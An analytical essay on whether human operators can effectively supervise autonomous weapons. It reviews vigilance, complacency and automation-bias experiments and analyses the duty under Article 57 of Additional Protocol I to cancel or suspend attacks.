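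After the fourth block, people with the alternating program caught more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. People with the steady program caught far fewer, although they had detected faults well when they did the job by hand. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the program off without warning. The group used to the steady program improved but never detected faults as well as the other group.

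Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments of this kind, involving 40 people, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. The difference between the steady and alternating reliability conditions became substantial after about 20 minutes. But when participants had only the gauges to monitor, they caught the program's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was.

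That last result may seem to conflict with Mackworth's because the gauges were probably easier to watch than his pointer. A fault on a gauge stayed visible for up to ten seconds, and the program missed at least two in every block, whereas a double jump of the pointer was over in an instant.

Participants in the 1992 experiment were told that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also that they should focus on the other two tasks. They seem to have given their attention to the work that visibly needed it, so "complacency" may be a slightly unfair word for their behavior. An operator who has to answer the radio and watch a second screen is likely to do the same, and may be right to do so most of the time.

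In this experiment, higher reliability did not appear to make people worse at catching failures. People with a program that caught 14 of 16 faults did no worse than people with one that caught 9. But if the groups were of equal size, each had only six members, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Both programs also failed far more often than any army would accept in a weapon. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could limit performance even at reliabilities of 99 per cent or more, which seems likely but goes beyond what the experiment tested. The vigilance experiments provide better evidence that high reliability lowers detection, because people in them missed more signals when signals were rarer. A very reliable weapon works consistently and rarely fails, so its operator would face both problems.

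### Taking over after a failure

An operator who notices a failure may still be unable to correct it, and automation can make correction harder. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why, writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they do not know how to automate. These tasks are usually watching for rare faults and dealing with emergencies.

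People are bad at watching automation for rare failures. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" because nobody can maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A drop in detection of about 10 per cent does not justify the word "impossible". Her account of emergencies, which doesn't depend on vigilance, is more convincing.

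An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching the automation may have become a beginner again. When the automation fails, something is usually already wrong with the plant, and the operator needs more skill than normal operation required. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had learned their skills under manual control, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

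The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Workers who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A person who has to take over in seconds can act only on minimal information. Automation may even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the automation can no longer do so, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

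Bainbridge's argument applies especially to weapons that are autonomous because people are too slow. If a computer decides faster than a person, and takes more into account, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

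Bainbridge supported the argument with examples, not an experiment. Researchers later tested parts of it, using the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty of taking over from automation. In a 1995 experiment, they automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that reasons from stored rules, and then made it fail. Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control people had kept while the system was working. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a similar test, in which 30 people shared a control task with a computer in various ways. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the actions.

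In a separate experiment in 1992, however, Parasuraman and colleagues found no measurable loss of performance after automating one of the three simulator tasks for ten minutes at a time and then handing it back. But ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade, and only six people tried each version. Participants also missed many of the automation's small deviations. When asked afterwards, they reported half of those in tracking, 40 per cent of those on the gauges and a quarter of those in fuel management. The experimenters had discouraged them from searching for deviations, so these rates would be too low for an operator whose main job was to find them.

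Before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, warned that air defence operators with little to do might be slow to detect an abnormal situation and take too long to decide how to respond. Over time, they could also lose the skills needed to intervene. He thought that good supervision required a skilled operator in fairly continuous and meaningful contact with the process, but admitted that nobody knew how to arrange this without losing some of the benefits of automation. The trade-off is hard for a weapon that has to fire in seconds, because an operator who takes part in every engagement will stay in practice but will also slow the weapon down.

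### One operator, several weapons

Giving an operator more weapons to supervise would cure boredom, but the weapons then compete for attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator looks at each weapon's display for three seconds in turn. If one weapon fails at a random moment, the average wait until the operator looks at it is about half a full round:

delay ≈ number of weapons × 3 seconds ÷ 2

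That delay is 6 seconds with four weapons and 24 seconds with sixteen. With sixteen, it can reach almost 48 seconds, and the operator still has to interpret the failure and act. An alarm that points to the right display would remove most of this delay, but only for failures the machine can detect itself.

Engineers have a simple way to estimate how many drones one person can run. They divide the time a drone can safely go without attention by the time the operator needs to deal with it, and add one. If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention:

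9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 drones

This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In reality drones may have to queue, or the operator may not realize that one of them is waiting. If these delays add two minutes to each minute of attention, the estimate falls to four:

9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1 = 4 drones

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that adding waiting times to a simulation of several drones cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent. The main source of delay was loss of situation awareness. Management by exception, in which the machine proceeds unless the operator objects, resembles a weapon with a human on the loop and should leave the operator with less to do, but predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent. At that rate, a predicted capacity of twelve drones would drop to about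 eight, and in the worst case it would drop to four. These predictions of how many drones a person can manage do not measure how many failures the person would catch.

Cummings describes a simulated console for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. In an experiment closer to the work of a real crew, 42 US Navy personnel used a two-screen simulator to supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft.

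A follow-up with 42 students at the University of Virginia used the same numbers of missiles and did not confirm the earlier estimates, so 16 is not an established natural limit. Both groups were also busy redirecting missiles rather than waiting for one to malfunction.

Older experiments on watching several displays had conflicting results on whether performance declines over time. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the performance of people who watched three displays at once declined from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout. A crew's steady performance over a long shift is therefore weak evidence that it is catching most failures.

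### When most alarms are false

Even a vigilant operator has a problem if failures are rare. Suppose a weapon fails once in 1,000 engagements. Its operator catches 90 per cent of the failures but also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the sound engagements. In 100,000 engagements there are 100 failures, so the operator raises:

100 × 0.90 = 90 real alarms

99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995 false alarms

90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 0.018

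Fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms are real. For each failure the operator catches, there are about 55 false alarms, in which the operator wanted to stop a weapon that was right. Stopping the weapon on every alarm therefore makes sense only if letting a failure through is more than about 55 times as bad as cancelling a sound engagement. That could well be true of a drone hunting trucks near a village, because the trucks will probably be there later, but it is much less likely for a ship's last defence against a missile.

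Operators will experience the results of this calculation even if they never do it. The weapon almost always turns out to have been right, colleagues complain about cancelled engagements, and commanders begin to doubt the operator's warnings. A natural response is to demand stronger evidence before stopping the weapon.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of the cost. In its simplest version, sound and failed engagements produce evidence that follows two bell curves of the same width. The operator's ability to tell them apart is the distance between the curves:

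d′ = z(share of failures caught) − z(share of false alarms)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For this operator:

d′ = 1.28 − (−1.65) = 2.93

Suppose the operator becomes more cautious and cuts false alarms from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, where z is −2.58. If the operator's ability stays at 2.93, z for the share of failures caught is 2.93 − 2.58 = 0.35, or about 64 per cent. Missed failures rise from 10 to 36 in every 100, even though the operator's eyesight and attention have not worsened.

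The table adds a weapon that is ten times as reliable. All figures are for 100,000 engagements.

| Weapon fails | Operator | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 | Quick to object | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Once in 1,000 | Cautious | 64 | 36 | 500 | 11% |
| Once in 10,000 | Quick to object | 9 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Once in 10,000 | Cautious | 6 | 4 | 500 | 1.3% |

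With the better weapon, even the cautious operator's alarms are nearly always false, which pushes the operator to become even more cautious about raising them. This is a second way reliability can lower detection, and it can happen even when the operator is not bored or distracted. Experience does little to correct it, because someone who supervises 100 engagements a year with the better weapon would see a failure about once a century.

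This does not make an unreliable weapon preferable. Even if the operator of the better weapon caught nothing, ten failures would get through, the same number as with the worse weapon and an operator who was quick to object. But this comparison assumes that failures are spread out evenly. Failures with a common cause tend to occur together, as when a Patriot battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. A good average record does not protect against such a cluster, and an operator who has learned to dismiss every doubt is badly prepared for one. The participants with a steady program were in a similar position when it stopped working altogether.

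### From volunteers to crews

Most of these experiments tested volunteers who sat safely at a console for a couple of hours at most. Military crews are better trained and have much more at stake, so they may miss fewer failures. But motivation evidently does not eliminate the problem, since the research began with trained, motivated military observers who missed submarines in wartime.

Fatigue almost certainly makes operators worse at detecting rare failures. People are particularly poor at watching for infrequent signals after disrupted sleep. Disrupted sleep is common in war, and a half-hour laboratory session hardly reproduces it.

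Operators in danger might correct more or fewer faults than laboratory volunteers do. Danger may keep a crew alert, especially for the first minutes of an attack, but it also changes the consequences of a mistake. A volunteer who presses a key for a fault that isn't there loses nothing, while an air-defence operator who wrongly stops the weapon may be killed by the missile it would have intercepted. Operators under fire therefore have a strong reason to let a doubtful engagement go ahead. The same people might be much quicker to stop it if they were far from enemy lines and civilians were nearby.

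Expertise helps most with familiar signals. In one experiment, people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. An air-defence crew could probably learn to recognize a frozen symbol or a lost sensor feed in this way, but would probably find it harder to practise for a failure nobody has foreseen. Experience with the weapon can also make the crew worse at detecting failures if the weapon has worked correctly for years.

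Most of these experiments also tested people alone, whereas crews work in teams. A second person might notice what the first has missed, or might reinforce the mistake, as happened among the Patriot crews. Hawley complained that there were few facilities for studying automated air defence realistically, and proposed a low-cost simulator for whole teams, with the computer as a team member.

Participants in the laboratory tasks knew that failures would occur, often within minutes, and that a failure would appear as a pointer away from the middle of its gauge. But a weapon that has misidentified a target may show its operator nothing unusual. At least for failures of this kind, the detection rates in these experiments are therefore more likely to overestimate how well a real crew would do than to underestimate it.

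## Laboratory evidence on spotting a wrong identification

The volunteers in the monitoring experiments had to notice faults that a machine had missed. An operator checking a weapon's identification of a target must instead decide whether to believe it. The operator may accept a wrong identification, which is an error of commission, or reject a correct one out of algorithm aversion. Psychologists study both errors by showing people a picture along with a machine's identification of it, and counting how often they accept the identification.

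### Camouflaged soldiers and friendly targets

Engineers have designed two systems that let a soldier query a possible target with a microwave or laser signal. If the target returns the signal, the system identifies it as a friend. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) tested whether people would rely on such aids sensibly. They showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army post, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, while others had an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time.

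The rate of misuse, or relying on the aid too much, was 0.27. The rate of disuse, or relying on it too little, was 0.13. Misuse was more common however reliable the aid was. If these rates are shares of the slides on which the aid was wrong and right respectively, as the terms suggest, they do not mean that misuse caused more mistakes overall. For 200 slides:

Aid right 90 per cent of the time: 20 × 0.27 ≈ 5 errors of misuse, 180 × 0.13 ≈ 23 of disuse

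Aid right 60 per cent of the time: 80 × 0.27 ≈ 22 errors of misuse, 120 × 0.13 ≈ 16 of disuse

When an aid is usually right, most operator mistakes come from ignoring it. An army might still worry more about operators trusting the aid when it is wrong, if the aid's errors are the ones that kill its own soldiers.

Some of the misuse may not have been caused by reliance on the aid. A student who failed to see a well-hidden soldier that the aid also missed would have answered "nobody there" even without the aid. To distinguish such errors from reliance, an experimenter needs to know what people thought before they received the aid's advice.

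An infantry experiment, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested a combat identification aid on an M16A2 rifle. Visibility and the aid's reliability (100 or 60 per cent) both affected how many friendly targets participants engaged. Neither had a detectable effect on how many enemies they missed, but the statistics suggest there were only about twelve participants, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

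### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that did record people's first answers. In 2022, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. The countries were the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

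Respondents could tell the aeroplanes apart by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then completed ten test rounds, the last five harder than the first five. They had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could see some of the features only partly or not at all.

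After each answer, most respondents received advice and could change their minds. The researchers varied three things at random:

- The adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.
- The advice was right or wrong.

That makes eight conditions. In a ninth, the survey told respondents that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

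People changed their answers in 23 per cent of rounds with advice. They were most likely to switch when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more readily for an algorithm than for a human. They also switched more often in harder rounds.

The curve in the paper's title shows how often people switched their answers after AI advice, depending on their background in AI. The researchers measured background with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted switching rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

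This is plausible, but switching is not necessarily an error. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, and the curve does not separate those switches from bad ones. The top of the curve is also less certain because few people scored that high. Three-quarters of the sample fell in roughly the bottom third of the scale.

The practice scores also make it unclear whether people showed automation bias. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice aeroplanes right, or 53 per cent, which is hardly better than chance. If they did no better in the test rounds, following advice that was itself right only about half the time barely reduced their accuracy. They could not have known how bad the advice was, and it is hard to say how much someone who is guessing should rely on an "extensively tested" algorithm.

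### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. The researchers compared these respondents with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

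The study measured errors only in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where people could check the advice against the picture.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, in wrong-advice rounds only | 18.2% | 8.3% |

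The second and last rows differ because they have different denominators. Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so one would expect roughly this many easy rounds with AI advice:

702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 for the civilians

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 for the cadets

The actual totals are close to these. The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent therefore appear to be shares of all such rounds, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. If the advice was wrong in half of them, the rates double:

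143 ÷ 796 ≈ 18 per cent

20 ÷ 258 ≈ 8 per cent

This agrees well with the regression, which covered 870 rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The regression gives better estimates of how often wrong advice misled people, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets. The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the cadets made only 20 such errors.

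The same correction makes the figures for rejecting correct advice look very odd. If the advice was right in half the rounds, 718 rejections out of about 796 would mean that civilians rejected correct advice nine times in ten. A more likely explanation is that the researchers defined following advice as switching to match it. Someone who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it apparently counted as rejecting the advice.

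Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate people's distrust of the algorithm from confidence in their own first answers. They still conclude that people were more likely to dismiss correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that cadets were as prone to this as civilians. Neither conclusion is reliable. Cadets were probably right more often at first, so more of their "rejections" would have been cases where they agreed with the algorithm. Cadets may well also have been better than civilians at accepting useful corrections.

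### Why the cadets did better

The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aeroplanes correctly, against 52 per cent for the civilians. Unlike someone who is guessing, a person who can see that the wing has the wrong shape has a reason to overrule the algorithm.

The difference between the groups remained large after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a crude test of skill. Cadets might also have taken the exercise more seriously because they expect to use such systems in combat. The experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from skill, effort, military training or the kind of person who gets into West Point.

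The regression also cannot separate the effect of being a cadet from that of being American, because the civilians came from all nine countries and it did not adjust for country.

The surveys were three years apart. The researchers argue that this hardly matters, because recognizing an aeroplane does not depend on knowing about technology and most people still know little about AI. The first reason is convincing, but the second is less so, because by 2025 many students had used chatbots and seen them give wrong answers confidently, which could have made them readier to question an algorithm. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians surveyed in 2022 agreed. Surveying civilians again in 2025 would have shown how much of this difference was due to the passage of time.

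The comparison undermines an assumption behind the original survey. Horowitz and Kahn justified using the general public by saying there was no reason to expect them to differ from the military personnel who would identify aircraft in reality. If even cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, the public's results may be a poor guide to how a trained crew would perform.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. The researchers treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to the information they had, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one. Relying on a description of a weapon's testing is safe only if the description is true, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had also heard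 that their system was trustworthy.

Both the cadets and the matched civilians treated advice from a machine much like advice from a person. Some of what the researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which an operator might also show to a colleague. The captain of the Vincennes, for example, relied on wrong information from people he trusted.

### A robot's random objections

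Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They presented their task as a drone warfare simulation and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol. With no time limit, participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

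The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it was much less reliable than that suggested, because it disagreed with participants at random in half the rounds. No participant learned during the simulation whether they or the robot had been right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
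| Changed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Since most first answers were right, most of the robot's objections were wrong, and people who gave in to them usually replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Still, people were more likely to keep a correct answer than a wrong one, and more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. That reluctance would give civilians some protection in a real targeting cell, but it could also lead an air-defence crew to accept a wrong "friendly" label too easily.

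Participants who kept their initial answer had been about 66 per cent confident in it, compared with about 49 per cent for those who changed theirs. In the first experiment, participants who changed their answer were no more confident afterwards; they had deferred to the robot while still doubting that it was right.

The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. In the second experiment, people changed their identifications in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a camera-equipped machine that only displayed its answers in a text box, against 67.9 per cent with the talking humanoid. A military console looks much more like the text box, so making it less human would probably not reduce its influence much.

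### Why the robot was harder to resist

Holbrook and colleagues found that people changed their minds in 58 to 67 per cent of disagreements with the robot. This figure is not directly comparable with the 18 per cent for civilians in the aircraft task, because it counts only rounds in which the robot disagreed. The aircraft figure includes rounds in which the person had already made the same mistake as the algorithm and had no correct answer to abandon.

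The practice scores allow a rough correction. If civilians' first answers were right 52 per cent of the time, about 414 of their 796 wrong-advice rounds contradicted a correct answer:

143 ÷ (796 × 0.52) ≈ 35 per cent

For the cadets:

20 ÷ (258 × 0.77) ≈ 10 per cent

These estimates assume that people did as well in the easy rounds as in practice. They narrow the gap for civilians considerably, but the robot still had more influence.

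The ability to check the evidence is probably the main reason for the remaining difference. In the easy aircraft rounds, people could compare a picture with a guide, whereas in the drone task the symbol had vanished and looking at the image for longer would not bring it back. Participants in the drone task had unlimited time and still deferred more than people who had seconds to identify an aeroplane. The officers in Gaza who listened to a voice on a phone were in a similar position, because they could not tell from the voice whether Lavender had linked the phone to the right man.

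Feedback may also have helped in the aircraft task, at least in practice, where people learned how good they were. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had no such guide, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given that belief, changing their answers made sense. Suppose a person is right with probability *p*, an adviser is right with probability *q*, and they err independently. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

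p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If a person who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees with a robot they believe is right 80 per cent of the time, they should put their own chance of being right at 0.14 ÷ 0.38, or about 37 per cent, and switch to the robot's answer. But the participants overestimated the robot, which was right only 50 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, the person's chance of being right is 70 per cent, and they should have kept their own answer. In general, people should defer only to an adviser who is more accurate than they are.

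Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have worked out that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was faulty. But 12 rounds were too few to reliably tell the random robot from one that was right 80 per cent of the time. The more accurate robot would have disagreed with a person who was right 70 per cent of the time in about 38 per cent of rounds, or four or five out of 12. The random robot disagreed in about six.

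An operator who works with the same system for months could do better, but only if someone reports back on which identifications were wrong, and that may never happen after an air strike.

A real identification system should also be right far more often than half the time. Operators would then usually be right to defer to it, and the habit would be harder to break when the system failed. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An experiment with random advice may therefore underestimate how often a crew would accept a mistake by a weapon that is rarely wrong.

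Both the aircraft and the drone experiments asked people to commit to a judgment before they received advice, which could have made them more willing to disagree with it. On an air-defence console, the machine's classification comes first, and an operator who has already seen a hostile symbol may never form an independent opinion.

### Silence, stakes and soldiers

The aircraft experiment could not measure errors of omission. Respondents either received advice or had no chance to change their answer, so nobody had to notice a problem that the algorithm had failed to report. The cadets' good results are therefore weak evidence of how well a crew would notice a missing warning. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared incorrect advice with missing advice at the first failure after a long run of correct automation. A version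 of their design with aircraft could test whether people who are good at rejecting a wrong label are also good at noticing a missing warning.

No one in these experiments could be hurt, and the cadets faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Some evidence suggests that people are more careful in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on AI advice, most of them about civilian decisions. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people earn small sums for quick online tasks, and these participants had no stake or expertise in what they judged. Another three of the nine tested experts on tasks from their own jobs and found much weaker bias. The four that found no bias also tested experts on suitable tasks.

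The survey suggests that people in many of the earlier studies had no incentive to check the advice. That may be right, but the experts also knew more, so their better results do not show that higher stakes alone would help. High stakes can even give a crew under fire a reason to accept a doubtful identification of a target as hostile.

Experiments with serving personnel could help settle this, but much of the recent military research has measured attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko, some of it with Robert Sparrow, that includes a survey of American cadets and an experiment on trust in AI in the US military. They report that some military participants trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about how the armed forces should use and oversee it. Those views are encouraging, but an officer who favours strict oversight might still miss a wrong identification.

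Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, were suspicious of a robot adviser. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Even when participants agreed with the robot, they tended to give their own reasons, such as saving more lives. They might be less sceptical if it identified objects in a photograph, because that seems a more natural job for a computer than moral judgment. People's written statements about trust are also weak evidence of how they act. In the drone simulation, many participants changed their answers to match the robot's while still unsure that it was right.

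## The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The experiments suggest that operators will sometimes let a weapon strike the wrong target without realizing it. Whether that breaks the law depends largely on the duty to take precautions, set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

### What an attacker must do

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. It then sets specific duties for people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack.

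After deciding to attack, the attacker must still cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Unlike the verification duty, which applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, the cancellation clause does not specify who must act, so it plausibly covers anyone who can stop the attack, including an operator with an abort button.

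The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so these duties also apply to air-defence crews. But Article 57 protects civilians, and the airmen killed by Patriot missiles were not civilians. A ship that fires at an airliner over the sea is probably covered by a separate paragraph of the article, which requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses.

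Much depends on the meaning of "feasible", which Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, take to be practically possible in the circumstances, counting both humanitarian and military considerations. They think an attacker must use any sensor that would make identification more reliable, if feasible. For example, a commander might send a drone to locate enemy forces before launching an autonomous weapon into the area. The commander could lawfully skip this step if the risk to the drone outweighed the value of the information it might gain, or if another operation needed the drone more.

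By this standard, the American planners who targeted the school at Minab could probably have done more, since looking at a public map puts nobody at risk. Even on a day with 1,000 targets, ten people could check each one for three minutes in five hours.

### Who is bound

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. The treaty therefore did not bind the American forces that bombed Iran in 2026 or the Israeli forces that used Lavender in Gaza.

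Customary law binds even states that have not joined Additional Protocol I. It consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. The ICRC holds that the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist in customary law, which covers civil wars as well as wars between states. Schmitt and Thurnher agree that Article 57 of the Protocol reflects customary law.

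The exact content of the customary rule is less certain. Giving a personal view at a round table, a speaker from the Israeli military accepted that custom requires certain precautions, but noted disagreement about the rule's scope and wording (IIHL, 2021). A critic of an American or Israeli strike therefore cannot settle a close case by quoting Article 57, because either government could reply that its customary duty is narrower.

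### Apparent to whom?

The treaty does not specify who has to learn of the error. On one reading, the duty to cancel arises only when someone actually learns of it, so an operator who never notices the error has no duty to act. If the weapon has no communications link, there may be nobody who could notice.

On the other reading, an attacker may not remove the means of learning that an attack should be cancelled or suspended, because otherwise the side that monitored its weapons least would have the fewest duties. Diakonia, a Swedish organization that publishes guidance on humanitarian law, does not address this dispute directly, but its account of the rule fits this reading better. It writes that the parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground. An attacker who launches a weapon that nobody can monitor or stop has only the earlier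 estimates to rely on.

The words "becomes apparent" in the cancellation clause favour the first reading, because they describe an event that may never happen. But Article 57 also imposes duties of constant care and verification, which apply even if no one ever learns of a mistake. Deliberately arranging not to learn of mistakes is hard to reconcile with those duties.

This dispute stems from a broader one about what humanitarian law regulates. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) describes two approaches. If the law regulates only effects, a military may use any combination of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. Software that breaks off an attack when it detects a bus could then fulfil the duty to cancel by itself. If the law also requires human judgment during operations, such software is not enough. Boulanin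 and colleagues find that existing law gives no general answer, and states are still arguing about it in Geneva.

### Shells, missiles and loitering weapons

The second reading of Article 57 needs a limit. If the article prohibited every weapon that its user could not stop once it was fired or dropped, it would prohibit ordinary artillery and unguided bombs. It is very unlikely that so many states with artillery would have ratified such a treaty.

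The first reading also needs a limit, because taken literally it would let a commander switch off a working camera so that no error ever became apparent. Schmitt and Thurnher give a similar example, in which a weapon can distinguish military from civilian aircraft but the attacker leaves the relevant sensors off while using it where airliners may be flying. They consider this clearly unlawful under the ban on indiscriminate attacks, and do not rely on the duty to cancel. Still, it is hard to see why an attacker who may not leave the weapon's sensors off would be free to switch off the operator's camera.

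A more defensible rule requires attackers to keep, where feasible, the means to learn of an error and stop the attack. This is not feasible for a shell, and it is also less necessary because a person has chosen the target and the shell arrives soon afterwards.

A loitering weapon chooses its target later, and more can change in the meantime. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter a target area at random, on average once every ten minutes. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* minutes is

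1 − e^(−t/10)

The chance is about 6 per cent for a shell that lands after 40 seconds and about 98 per cent for a weapon that searches for 40 minutes. A check of the area just before firing would reveal most of what matters for the shell, but not for the loitering weapon.

Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, a distance it would take four hours to fly at an assumed 500 miles an hour. A target such as a bridge won't move in that time, but the number of people on it may change. The Tactical Tomahawk, by contrast, can receive a new target in flight. If a navy has both missiles available, the duty to choose the less harmful weapon may require it to use the one it can redirect.

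Schmitt and Thurnher apply a similar test to autonomous weapons generally. The attacker must use a human-controlled weapon instead if it would cause less harm to civilians, with no lower chance of success and no significant risk to its operator. The test can also be applied to leaving out a radio link. Leaving it out removes little real opportunity to stop an attack if the enemy would jam the link anyway, but saving money is a much weaker reason to omit a link that would probably work.

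### Before launch or during the attack

Schmitt and Thurnher treat the commander's order to send the weapon into battle as the decisive moment. The commander must understand the weapon's limits, including the levels of doubt and civilian harm at which its software will prevent it from firing, and must judge whether it will operate lawfully where it is sent. They accept that nobody may be able to change its settings afterwards. A commander who expects jamming should recognize that launch will probably be the last chance to exercise judgment.

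They do not give that commander unlimited freedom. As time passes after a person last programs the weapon, the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows, and using the weapon generally becomes less reasonable. For instance, people's movements around a target may change after analysts have studied them. Under this argument, commanders could use weapons without links but would have to keep their searches short.

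The United States took a similar approach in the 2012 version of its directive on autonomous weapons, which required an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the time its commander intended, or else stop or seek further instructions. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost communications, it was not allowed to select new targets by itself. Anyone who authorized or operated such weapons had to do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. These limits were sensible, but they were policy, which the Pentagon can change, and they do not settle whether the law ever requires a communications link.

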